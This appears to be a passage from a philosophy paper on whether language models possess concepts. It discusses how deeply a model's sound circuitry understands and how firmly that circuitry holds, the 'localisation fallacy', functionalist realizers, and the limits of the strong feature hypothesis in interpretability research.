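Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its sound circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry is recruited when it should be and controls the output. Shallow understanding with firm hold and deep understanding with weak hold both produce patchy answers, but they need different remedies. Rai and colleagues studied models that failed to balance parentheses, and raised their accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms the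 models already had. Amplification could not have done this if the models had lacked the relevant mechanism.

The distinction resembles the one between an ability and its exercise. Someone who knows how to spell "accommodate" may still misspell it when she is tired. We still credit people with such abilities because their lapses are usually rare. If a model's sound circuitry is overridden most of the time, we may be reluctant to say that the model has the concept, however deep the circuitry is. The four conditions don't settle how much hold on the model's behavior is enough.

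### The localisation fallacy

Suppose researchers study how a model chooses which symptom a doctor should ask about next. They might reason as follows:

1. When a case description reads like a textbook, the model makes this choice with a sound circuit, C, that includes its preeclampsia features.
2. When patients describe the same symptoms in their own words, the model makes the choice without C.
3. So in those cases no sound circuitry produces the model's choice.
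4. So in those cases the model doesn't understand what it is doing, and perhaps it doesn't understand preeclampsia at all.

This is the localisation fallacy. Step 3 doesn't follow without the further premise that the model has no sound circuitry except C. Queloz and Beckmann warn of a related error, which is seeing that a crude shortcut contributes to an answer and concluding that the model doesn't understand. Claude's rough estimate of a sum is a poor method on its own, but it is part of a sound one when combined with the last digit.

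Davies could reply that he has argued for the missing premise, since he required all exercises of one concept to have a common cause. He could accept that the model handles both kinds of case soundly and still deny that it applies one concept in both, so calling the inference a fallacy doesn't answer him. A better answer is that his requirement, if it rules out alternative routes, may imply that people lack concepts too. Neuroscientists describe something similar in people, which they call *degeneracy*. The brain can sustain one capacity through different pathways, so when one fails another may take over.

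If we dropped Davies's requirement altogether, we could no longer exclude the phrasebook speaker, who also handles different sentences by different means. But each of her hundred states deals with only one sentence, whereas each of Chen and colleagues' two circuits handled the task whatever the names were. Davies's requirement could therefore be weakened to one about depth, so that the model needs reusable states but doesn't have to use the same ones every time.

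### What dispersed realizers change

Functionalists hold that different creatures can realize the same mental state differently. Their definition requires only that *some* internal state play the role, so it also allows one system to use different states on different occasions. Polyphony is therefore no objection to the realizer reply, but it weakens two inferences that researchers might draw from that reply. A feature that plays the role in some cases is weaker evidence that the model has the concept, because in other cases the model may misapply the feature or other features may outweigh it. Failing to find such a feature, or finding it inactive, is also weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the model may be using a different internal state.

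In Queloz and Beckmann's account, a polyphonic model consistently has the capacity to recruit *some* sound circuitry and let it decide the output. This capacity belongs to the whole model, so their study of mechanisms leads back to something like Evans's view that a concept is an ability, though they add that the mechanisms behind it may vary. Bennett and Hacker would still ask why this capacity should be called understanding. They could agree that the concept isn't located in any part of the model, but their reason would apply equally to a model with one tidy circuit for each task.

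The view that features are concepts has more trouble. If a concept is a particular item inside the thinker, defenders of this view must say which of the Texas features is Claude's concept of Texas. If it is the whole family, the concept is a group of items that researchers put together because they play similar roles, which is close to what a realizer theorist would say. If we sort by content, as Margolis and Laurence suggest, the features are tokens of one concept only if they have the same content, and they seem to differ slightly. Perhaps Claude has several concepts where English has one word. But the case for inner symbols was that one item recurs in all of someone's thoughts about a thing, and each departure from this weakens the case.

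Pattern theorists have the least to revise, because they never expected a concept to have one location. In practice, though, attributing a concept to a model predicts less than attributing one to a person, because a model can define a concept and still misuse it, as GPT-4o's failed ABAB poem showed. Pattern theorists also have to distinguish deep but weakly held understanding from shallow but firmly held understanding, which can look alike over a given set of answers. They can do so only by considering what the model would do in other conditions, such as with more room to reason before it answers.

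### Concepts without features

All of this assumes that a model's knowledge consists of features, even if one concept can correspond to several. According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, everything a network represents is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand, so a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Considerable evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent *many* things as directions. But this does not imply the strong hypothesis, and at least one researcher who works on sparse autoencoders has argued against it.

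Concepts and features may not match one to one, partly because it is unclear what counts as a single concept. It is not obvious, for example, whether a network should have one direction for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A computation may also need internal variables that correspond to nothing in the text. A program that repeats an operation ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and nobody could work out the count's purpose from the program's inputs and outputs. Someone who labels features by reading the passages that activate them would probably mislabel such a variable or discard it.

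Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* gives the most important reason to doubt that each concept has its own feature. A chess player might have an inner picture of the board, but choosing a move in the picture is the same problem as choosing one at the board. At some point she has to be disposed to move the knight correctly without consulting a further representation of the rule. Dennett calls this tacit representation. The chess program that tends to get its queen out early has a similar disposition, and a network could tacitly represent how knights move through many small mechanisms, without a direction for the rule.

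This may also explain how Claude 3 Sonnet could list London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no feature. They took the missing features as a sign that many were still to be found, and they may be right. But the model may be able to name some boroughs without having a feature for them. Extracting more features would not easily settle the question, because the features an autoencoder finds depend on the method, and a large enough autoencoder could learn a separate direction for every passage in its training data.
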